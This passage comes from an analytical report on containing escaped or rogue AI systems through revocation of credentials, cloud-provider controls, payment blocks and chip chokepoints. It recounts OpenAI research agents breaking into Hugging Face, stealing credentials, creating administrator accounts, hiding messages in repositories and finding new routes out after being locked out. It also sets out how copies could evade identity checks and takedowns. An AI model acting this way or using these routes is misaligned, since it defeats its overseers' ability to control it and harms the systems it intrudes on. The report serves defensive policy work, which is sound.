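| An AI model spreading through hacked computers | Possibly | Unknown | No |
| Weights saved by a willing owner | No | No | Yes |

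A saved weights file doesn't connect to any server on its own. A developer could add a remote delete command to the program that runs it, but would have to expect users to remove the command or run the weights with other software. An owner who wanted to keep the model could also store a spare copy offline, where no command would reach it.

A model that had copied itself onto hacked computers would be more like a botnet. The computers' owners would want it gone, and internet providers could help find those owners. If the copies coordinated through a server, police might seize it and try to use it to remove them, as they did with Emotet. The takedowns therefore give more hope of containing AI systems without an operator than of stopping people who run dangerous models on their own hardware. Still, unwanted copies can survive for years if they don't bother anyone, as Conficker did.

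### How AI models differ from malware

Large models need scarce chips, which makes them easier to stop than malware in one way. Conficker could use almost any unprotected Windows computer and run unnoticed in the background. A botnet of five million office computers might contain very few machines that could run a leading open-weight model. Running the model would also use a lot of power and slow other work, so the computer's owner would have more reason to investigate than Conficker's victims did. This advantage will shrink if small models become capable enough to replicate on ordinary devices.

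Cutting communications would achieve less against an AI agent than against a botnet. An infected computer that can't reach its controller keeps the malware's existing functions but gets no new orders, so the domain blocks were useful even while millions of machines remained infected. An agent running on its own copy of the weights can work out its next step locally. Blocking messages from its operator wouldn't stop it from attacking other machines on the same network. Defenders would have to isolate or switch off the machine it was running on.

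A capable model might also respond to a takedown faster than the people behind Conficker, who needed about a month to produce a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day. It could write new code for contacting other copies or move to another host while defenders were seeking a court order. The botnet cases don't test this, because people designed Conficker's changes and arranged Emotet's return. To respond, a model would need at least one copy still running on adequate hardware.

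That makes it important to stop the copies at nearly the same time. Suppose a takedown stopped 94 percent of a model's running copies, the same as the share of core servers TrickBot lost. If the remaining 6 percent doubled every four days and defenders did nothing more, the model would regain its original number of copies in about 16 days. Recovery would take longer if the copies couldn't find enough machines with suitable chips, or if defenders had used the takedown to close the security holes the model had used to spread.

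## Revoking credentials and access

A company that issues passwords and keys can revoke them itself, often within minutes, whereas police needed captured servers, and sometimes court orders, to cut off botnets. Revocation is therefore one of the fastest ways to cut off an AI system, provided somebody issued the credential and knows about it.

Credentials, which prove to a computer system who may do what, come in four common types.

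- A password is a secret that a person types in. It usually works until someone changes it.
- An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to another program. Many have no expiry date.
- A token is a string that a server hands out after a login or similar check, normally for a limited time.
- A certificate is a file in which a trusted issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named person, company or machine. It carries an expiry date.

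Revocation can cut people off from a hosted model, and it can also cut a model off from the systems it acts on, such as an email service or a company database. The database's owner can revoke its access without the developer's help, but the model keeps running and may target another system.

### Carrying out a revocation

Changing one password is rarely enough, because a single login can give rise to several other credentials. A thorough revocation takes five steps.

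1. List every account, key, token and certificate the organisation has issued, along with any that an intruder may have created or read.
2. Disable the accounts. This blocks new logins, but a program that has already logged in may be able to continue.
3. End open sessions. Many systems accept a valid token without asking the issuer whether the account behind it still exists. An administrator has to delete the session, put the token on a blocklist or wait for it to expire.
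4. Replace shared secrets. When several programs use the same key, the owner has to create a new one, give it to every legitimate program and switch off the old one. Security staff call this rotation.
5. Confirm that nothing still works, by trying the old credentials and watching the logs for new accounts and unexplained requests.

Replacing credentials is hard to time. If an intruder still controls a machine, it can read the new key as soon as the key arrives, so defenders need to clean or rebuild the machine first. But an intruder that sees its first account disappear may use another to create more accounts, which is a reason to revoke all its access at once.

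### One hour or no expiry date

A thief who copies a token that expires an hour after the server issues it can use it for at most 60 minutes, and for 30 minutes on average if the theft happens at a random moment in that hour. A key with no expiry works until the owner revokes it. The table compares the longest possible exposure if the owner takes six days to notice, as OpenAI did in July after Hugging Face had locked its agents out.

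| Lifetime of the stolen credential | Owner revokes it after six days | Owner never notices |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 90 days | 6 days | 90 days |
| No expiry date | 6 days | No limit |

A stolen key that still works after six days has given the thief 144 hours of access, compared with at most one hour from a stolen one-hour token. The difference is even greater for credentials that people publish by accident, because a one-hour token in an old file has almost certainly expired by the time anyone finds it.

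Software can still do a lot in an hour. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the July intrusion, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over a weekend. Short token lifetimes also give little protection if the thief controls the machine that receives the tokens. Programs renew their tokens automatically, often with a second credential that lasts much longer, and a thief who has that credential can renew them too.

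### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's order of 12 June 2026 tested how quickly a developer could cut off users' access to a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while a small group of partners received Mythos, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

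On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat.

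The 90-minute deadline became the best-known detail of the episode, but it comes from one side's account of a phone call, and the models stayed up well past it. Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, cites a user's automated log in which access to Fable ended at 9:59 pm, 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive arrived and about seven and a half hours after the telephone deadline. Axios describes the directive as coming from the White House, while a US official quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

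The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Americans also lost access because the directive took effect immediately and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

An issuer can revoke access only as selectively as its records allow. A login to Claude shows that somebody controls an account, and perhaps that a card payment went through, but it doesn't prove the user's nationality, since a foreigner living in Ohio can have an American address and card. When a company buys access for its staff, Anthropic may not know who they are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls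 to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make the next suspension narrower but would require collecting more personal data from everyone.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless programming requests than before.

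Whether the models posed a special danger remains disputed. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders can't judge its reasoning. The episode is better evidence of how quickly access can be revoked, since a developer willing to obey withdrew a model worldwide in under five hours.

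### The same order against an open-weight model

Suppose the government had sent Z.ai the same order about GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and Z.ai had wanted to comply. The table compares the steps.

| Step | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| List who has access | Anthropic and its cloud partners have customer accounts | Nobody has a list of people with copies |
| Disable access | Anthropic and its partners stop offering the model | Z.ai and other hosts can close their services, but a private copy has no account to close |
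| End sessions | The developer's side stops answering requests | The owner's machine doesn't ask anyone for permission |
| Confirm | A test request fails | Nobody can test machines they don't know about |
| Add a safeguard and restore access | All requests pass through the new classifier | Z.ai can publish a classifier, and users can leave it out |

Anthropic knew all seven ways customers could reach Fable: four of its own products and three cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

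Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack shows how hosted and open-weight models differ for a user. The hosted models that refused the work were Fable 5 and an earlier Claude model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. They refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no provider could refuse the job or withdraw the model. This use was legitimate, but an attacker with the same model and hardware would be just as independent of providers.

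### How Hugging Face cut off an unknown intruder

The owner of a system can also use revocation to shut an AI agent out, as Hugging Face did in response to the July intrusion. OpenAI's agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to pick out serious security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

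It isn't clear how long the alert went unanswered. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the lockout came on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face first detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. But the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

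Hugging Face had AI agents read the full log of the intruder's actions and map which credentials it had touched, to find out what to revoke. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the intruder had stolen cloud credentials and other sensitive internal ones. Hugging Face closed the flaw that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

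Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It reported the intrusion to the police and, in its disclosure on 16 July, wrote that it couldn't tell which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert that at first seemed unrelated. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The match helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. The public learned of the link on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

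Those two credentials show the main strength of revocation, which is that the issuer can disable a credential without knowing who or what holds it, or where the holder is. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and until OpenAI connected the attack to the agents, nobody who knew of the attack could tell the agents' operator to stop them. A legal duty to report might not have shortened that delay. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published by Transformer, quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the intrusion seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

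According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of 20 July its staff ended six groups of processes that the models had started, disabled 311 software repositories that the models had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed earlier and which had been getting little traffic.

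OpenAI had also tried revocation before the intrusion. On 5 July its staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, blocked the paths the agents had used. Revocation removed the access OpenAI knew about, but OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July with agents that were looking for more, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw.

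### Identities for AI agents

When an agent logs in with its owner's password, other systems can't distinguish it from the owner. When many agents share a key, an administrator can't tell which one did the damage, and revoking the key stops them all. OpenAI's research agents shared a credential for the internal software service, and in early July the company removed it from new work as one of its repairs.

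*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A plane's registration number similarly leads to records of the plane and its owner. Someone dealing with an agent could look up whether it has passed safety checks, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this. It suggests tying an agent's actions to a person or company legally responsible for it, and building shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

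Revocation could work much as it does for certificates. A company that runs an agent would give it a signed identifier, and a bank or website would check the signature and a list of revoked identifiers before accepting a request. If the agent misbehaved, the bank would report the identifier to the company, the company would revoke it, and every service that checked the list would reject the agent. The company's other agents could keep working. A service that refreshed its list once an hour might accept the agent for up to an hour after the revocation, a delay similar to that of a token that expires after an hour.

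An agent could avoid identification by leaving out its identifier or by using a stolen password to pass for a human. A person running an open-weight model could also choose not to register it. Identifiers would stop such agents only if services refused anonymous automated requests. Services would then need a good way to tell software from people, which could mean more identity checks for everyone. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where an agent can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. That seems sensible, because banks already check who their customers are, while most websites don't.

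Companies have so far deployed parts of this. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in 2025, which lists a firm's agents in the same kind of directory as its employees' accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can identify the product but not necessarily the person using it. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The switch then blocks the agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes MuleSoft's claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in that claim, and a firm's switch can't block a credential that the agent has obtained from someone else. No identifier that all services check and honour appears to be in use yet.

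However quickly they can revoke access, all these products also depend on somebody noticing a problem. After July, OpenAI told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Axios also reports on a test of Anthropic's monitoring that ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed 20 all ten times. The testers designed these attacks specially, so the figures don't show how often the monitor would catch ordinary misbehaviour.

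### Credentials nobody knows about

Nobody can revoke a credential they don't know exists. For example, no employee had issued the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI removed, and they would have been missing from any list of approved accounts. OpenAI could still find them by searching its own system, but it had a harder task with credentials that belonged to other people.

OpenAI's public statement on the incident (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used one of these accounts to store stolen credentials and attack files between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI hadn't issued any of the four credentials, so it couldn't revoke them. It could only tell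 the services after it had worked out what its agents had done. The services could have acted sooner, but the requests may have looked to them like a customer logging in with the right key.

An issuer that doesn't know which credentials have been stolen can partly solve the problem by cancelling all of them. If a company replaces the secret key it uses to sign all its tokens, every token signed with the old key stops working, including stolen ones it didn't know about. Hugging Face did something similar on a smaller scale when it replaced secrets as a precaution. Legitimate users and programs also lose access until they get new credentials, and an overlooked program may fail when it is needed. Some companies also search public code for strings that look like keys and warn the issuer, which catches careless leaks but not keys that a thief keeps private.

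Revocation doesn't work on access that has no issuer or needs no credential. The July agents used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, which anyone may use without breaking into an account. A cryptocurrency wallet has a secret key that no company can cancel. An agent that opened a new account under a false name would have a valid credential, and the provider would have no reason to revoke it until it connected the account with the agent.

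Revoking credentials has the greatest consequences if the weights have left the developer. A copy on its owner's machine loses access to outside services when other people revoke its credentials, but it keeps running and can look for new ones. A copy on rented chips depends most on the login to the cloud account that pays for them. The cloud company can stop that copy by closing the account, if it can work out which account to close.

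## Cloud computing and payments

To switch off a copy of an AI model, a cloud company has to tell the copy's account apart from those of thousands of ordinary businesses that rent the same machines. Banks and payment firms could block the rent payments, but they would also have to recognise which customer is the AI.

### What a copy has to obtain

A copy running on rented hardware needs an account with a provider, an identity that passes the provider's checks, a means of payment, and a machine that keeps running. A human operator may supply all of these. A copy without an operator would have to get them itself or take over somebody else's.

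The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. Providers commonly rent out eight of Nvidia's H200 chips as one machine, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. That is just about enough to hold a one-terabyte model and the data it is working on. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the machine would cost $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month.

Opening a cloud account usually takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Large cloud companies also tend to limit how many AI chips a new customer can rent until staff approve more. Providers stop machines when a payment fails and reclaim discounted capacity at short notice, so to keep running, a copy of an AI would have to notice the problem in time and restart elsewhere.

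An agent that spreads by copying only its harness, without the model weights, needs far less computing power. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, discusses agents that spread this way. Such an agent could run on an ordinary server for a few dollars a month if it had a key, perhaps a stolen one, to a hosted model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. The attackers were presumably people, but an agent could have used the key just as well.

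### Finding the right account

An investigation may begin with the internet address an attack came from, as recorded by the victim. Public registers list the company that holds the address. If that company is a cloud provider, its logs should show which customer was using the address when the attack happened. The exact time matters because providers reassign addresses from one customer to another.

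The machine at that address may not hold the weights. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through an account they had broken into. The provider would have to follow the machine's connections, perhaps to a second company, until it reached the chips doing the inference. In July those chips belonged to OpenAI, and Hyperdimensional points out that somebody could therefore have identified them as a last resort. If a copy runs on rented machines, several companies may each have some of the records needed to trace it.

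Without an outside tip, a cloud provider has to search its own records for unusual customers. It can learn a lot without opening anyone's files.

| Record | What might stand out | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Several accounts share a card or phone number | A company keeps separate accounts for its teams |
| Billing | A new customer pays in advance for many chips | A start-up has just raised money |
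| Chip use | The chips are busy day and night | A service has users in every time zone |
| Network traffic | A terabyte leaves for another provider | A customer is making a backup |

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use such information to tell training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job had used. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in sync for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of requests. This would help more with finding a secret training run than an escaped copy, because a copy searching for security holes may use the same open-weight model and the same eight-chip setup as a shop's customer-service bot.

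Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready different monitoring tools are. They see no technological hurdle to controls at the data centre, such as switches that turn chips off or external measurements used to classify the work. They give their lowest readiness rating to software that analyses the code running on the chips, and warn that it may be easier to subvert. These estimates are preliminary and don't cover how often a tool would flag the wrong customer.

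False alarms would outnumber real detections because escaped copies would be rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers who rent AI chips, and ten of them host a copy. If its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag about 1,009 accounts, only nine of which host a copy. The provider could ask all of these customers for proof of identity, but it couldn't reasonably close all their accounts.

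The provider would get better evidence by reading customers' data, either searching their storage for known weights or looking at what the model was writing. The privacy objection to this is strong, since hospitals, law firms and newspapers keep confidential material on the same machines, and a government that can have those machines searched for AI models can have them searched for other things. The search may also fail, because customers can encrypt their files and some newer chips keep data encrypted even while a program is using it.

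A reasonable compromise would let providers analyse their own business records freely but open a customer's files only when they have specific evidence and, except in emergencies, a court order. This would let some copies go undetected.

Once the provider has found the account, it can pause the machines, preserve the disks as evidence and close all linked accounts together. It also has to check accounts that rent no chips, because storing a model costs far less than running it. At two cents per gigabyte, a one-terabyte model costs about $20 a month to store, compared with $17,000 to run. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a contained system may leave dormant clones on other devices and start up again when the restrictions relax. A cheap storage account with a different provider would be enough to hold such a clone, and its billing records would look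 normal.

### The case for making providers responsible

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside proposed that developers offer dangerous models only through cloud services and screen customers before giving them access. This would not stop anyone from using a copy that has already left the developer. Later the same year, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out AI chips run know-your-customer checks, as banks already do.

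Cloud providers are a practical point of control because they own the machines, know which account pays for each one, and can turn it off in minutes. A copy of an AI may change its code and its address, but without its own hardware it must use some provider's machines. Without a legal duty, providers have little reason to turn away a paying customer, and a strict provider may lose business to a lax one. Imposing the duty on all providers would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

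Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted customers from particular countries. Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this would have applied even if a provider was only aware of a high probability of such a transaction, so it couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs.

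Hosting companies wanted a lighter duty. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. This is understandable because providers can't see what the models do. But a dishonest customer would sign a false certification, which would mainly give the provider grounds for closing the account later.

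An executive order of January 2021, near the end of President Trump's first term, told the Commerce Department to propose the identity checks as a defence against hackers, according to BIS, the department's export-control bureau. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026.

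Even a final rule would leave gaps. An American accomplice, or anyone with a convincing American identity, would avoid the checks on foreigners. The reports would cover training, but an escaped copy needs only inference. Providers would also have to question all their customers to find out which ones were foreign, so Americans would lose some privacy too.

### Remote access to American chips

American law has gone further against Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. From October 2023, exporters couldn't send advanced chips to other countries for a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that such a company still seemed able to rent time on the same chips in a foreign data centre. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes how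 the Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The operator there bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill had not passed the Senate by 17 November (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

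BIS (2026) announced its own rule on remote access in mid-November, without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

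Splitting an order between linked data centres or renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed earlier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

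The legal basis for restricting rentals of computing capacity is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that such rentals weren't subject to export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It now says its 2023 rule already covered them. A company that loses business may well challenge this interpretation in court.

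The rule's record-keeping requirement is its most useful part for containing an escaped model, because it pushes data centres abroad to learn who their customers are. The 750-chip limit is far too high, since at eight chips per copy it would allow about 93 copies of a one-terabyte model, and customers from countries outside the embargo list have no limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed the January 2025 export control on the weights of advanced closed models, so the US now restricts the use of chips but not the weights.

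### Blocking the money

A copy that rents its chips needs an income. METR published a threat model in 2024 in which AI agents earn money, acquire chips and replicate. The size such a group could reach depends heavily on the rent. At $3 an hour, one chip costs $26,280 a year and an eight-chip copy about $210,000. An income of $10 million a year would support 47 copies if they spent all of it on chips. If the group doubled every four days, the rate Anthropic thought possible for copies spreading through household devices, its income would have to double just as fast, reaching $320 million a year after 20 days. Copies on hacked machines pay no rent, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

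Companies can block some forms of money much more easily than others.

| Form of money | Who can block it | How the block can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The bank, by its own decision or on an official order | The account is in an accomplice's name |
| Payment card | The card's issuer or the card network | The user has another card |
| Stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar | The issuer, even in a wallet it doesn't control | The holder swaps it for another currency first |
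| Bitcoin or ether at an exchange | The exchange | The holder withdraws it first |
| Bitcoin or ether in a self-held wallet | Nobody can block the wallet, but businesses can refuse the payment | Some sellers don't ask where the money came from |
| Prepaid cloud credit | The cloud provider | Nobody tells the provider about the customer |

American banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before they open an account. They also watch for suspicious payments and can often hold a transfer if someone warns them quickly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported that in 2023 its recovery team acted on 3,008 cases of fraud involving $758 million, and that banks held $538 million of it, or 71 percent. The team knew which transfers to look for because victims had complained, but nobody would complain about an AI agent that earned its money by selling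 honest work.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze money without involving a bank. They keep a list of blocked addresses in the program that runs the token, and the program rejects any transfer from an address on that list. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million in self-held wallets that investigators had connected to a fraud and human-trafficking ring in Southeast Asia. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers in the United States to be technically able to carry out orders to freeze tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

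Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI said that within days they had converted some of it to bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. Anyone can follow such transfers on the public ledger, and large exchanges will often block the money when it reaches them. But the wallet's holder can still pay anyone willing to accept it, including a cloud provider that takes cryptocurrency and asks customers few questions.

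New payment systems for AI agents differ in how closely they connect a payment to a person. Visa and Mastercard announced theirs in April 2025. A cardholder authorises an agent to spend, and the network gives the agent a substitute card number that the network can cancel. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds signed records of what the user told the agent to buy. If an agent using one of these systems misbehaves, investigators can question the person who authorised its spending.

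In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets programs pay websites without an account. The website responds to a program's request with a price, the program pays in stablecoins, and the website delivers the service. This is convenient for buying a single web search. If cloud companies sold computing power this way and asked for nothing else, they would have no customer records to search, and the stablecoin's issuer might be the only company that could intervene. Regulators could allow small anonymous purchases and still require an account for renting AI chips by the day.

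More identity checks would also mean more databases of passports and addresses. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy the personal data of 69,461 customers, including images of some customers' identity documents. A cloud company that checks its customers would create the same risk. It could reduce the risk by checking only customers who want many chips, and by having a specialist firm confirm each identity so that the cloud company keeps only the result.

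### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure whether models can carry out the steps needed to replicate themselves. Its tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute and money, copying the model onto a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. They include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI made the tasks simpler than their real-world equivalents.

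AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The five best models were better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there.

These models therefore mostly failed at steps other than getting past the providers. AISI combined identity checks with easier tasks in its published scores for each stage, so the checks may have been harder than the average suggests. Still, the result is evidence against relying on account sign-up forms to stop an AI system.

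If a model had an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four in a row about 13 percent of the time. It could try again after a failure, though, unless the failure alerted someone. A provider that notices repeated failed applications and tells other providers about them makes each attempt riskier. AISI also cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

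Other tests provide less evidence about accounts and payments. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents jobs on a realistic company cluster, such as keeping a service running, to see whether they would copy themselves to do them. The agents already had access to the cluster's resources, so they didn't have to pay anyone or prove who they were. *SOCK* (2025), a test in which agents work through typed commands, criticises earlier experiments for giving too little weight to the cost of compute and often ignoring whether a copy lasts.

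Newer experiments by Palisade Research and Anthropic show that models have since become better at copying themselves onto new machines, a step AISI had found them weak at. Palisade's models broke into the machines, so they didn't need a cloud account. No public test appears to have let a model earn real money, pass a real provider's identity check and keep a copy of itself running on a machine it rented. Such a test would be risky, so we can't infer from its absence whether a model would succeed.

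### Ways around the checks

Someone who uses a stolen cloud account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the real owner already has. The owner may notice the bill, but a large company might not spot an extra $576 a day for some time. Providers can help by warning customers at once about unusual spending and capping it until the customer approves it.

People can also lend their identities to a copy of an AI system, knowingly or not. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. The workers got jobs at more than 300 companies, many of which had presumably checked their documents. An AI system with money could pay for similar help. But an accomplice can go to prison, so identity checks may deter helpers even when they fail to reveal who the real customer is.

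Resellers rent chips in bulk and rent them out in smaller lots. The company that owns the machines may know only the reseller, so investigators also have to question the reseller, which may be in another country. This can take a long time. In 2024, BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms and that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in mid-2025, and American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An owner can act faster by making resellers agree in advance to identify any customer within an hour, and by switching off the machines if a reseller misses the deadline.

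On peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash, chip owners rent to strangers without a reseller, and Akash takes payment in cryptocurrency. The marketplace can remove a listing, and each owner can unplug the machine, but an owner with only a few chips is unlikely to investigate a customer who pays on time. *Personality self-replicators* mentions Moltbunker, a project advertised as letting AI agents run and copy themselves across a network with no central gatekeeper. The author suspects it is a cryptocurrency scam but thinks a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

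Foreign providers are the hardest to reach. The American remote-access rule applies to data centres abroad because their chips fall under American export law, and Nvidia may refuse to sell to them. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has stopped selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Such refusals have little effect on a provider that already has enough chips or buys them from a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei. If a copy were running in a data centre in Shenzhen, American officials could ask for its account to be closed, but the provider and the Chinese authorities would decide.

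## Tracking and disabling chips

American officials can't make a data centre in Shenzhen close a customer's account, but they have some influence over which chips it can buy. Large AI models run on chips that very few companies can make, so chips look like the strongest chokepoint. A government might want to decide who can buy a chip, track it after the sale, and disable it. Export controls, the main instrument in use, cover only the first of these.

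### Few designers, factories and machine makers

New AI chips depend on a handful of companies at each stage of production.

| Stage | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed at a distance by firms such as AMD and Google; Huawei in China |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light |
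| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |

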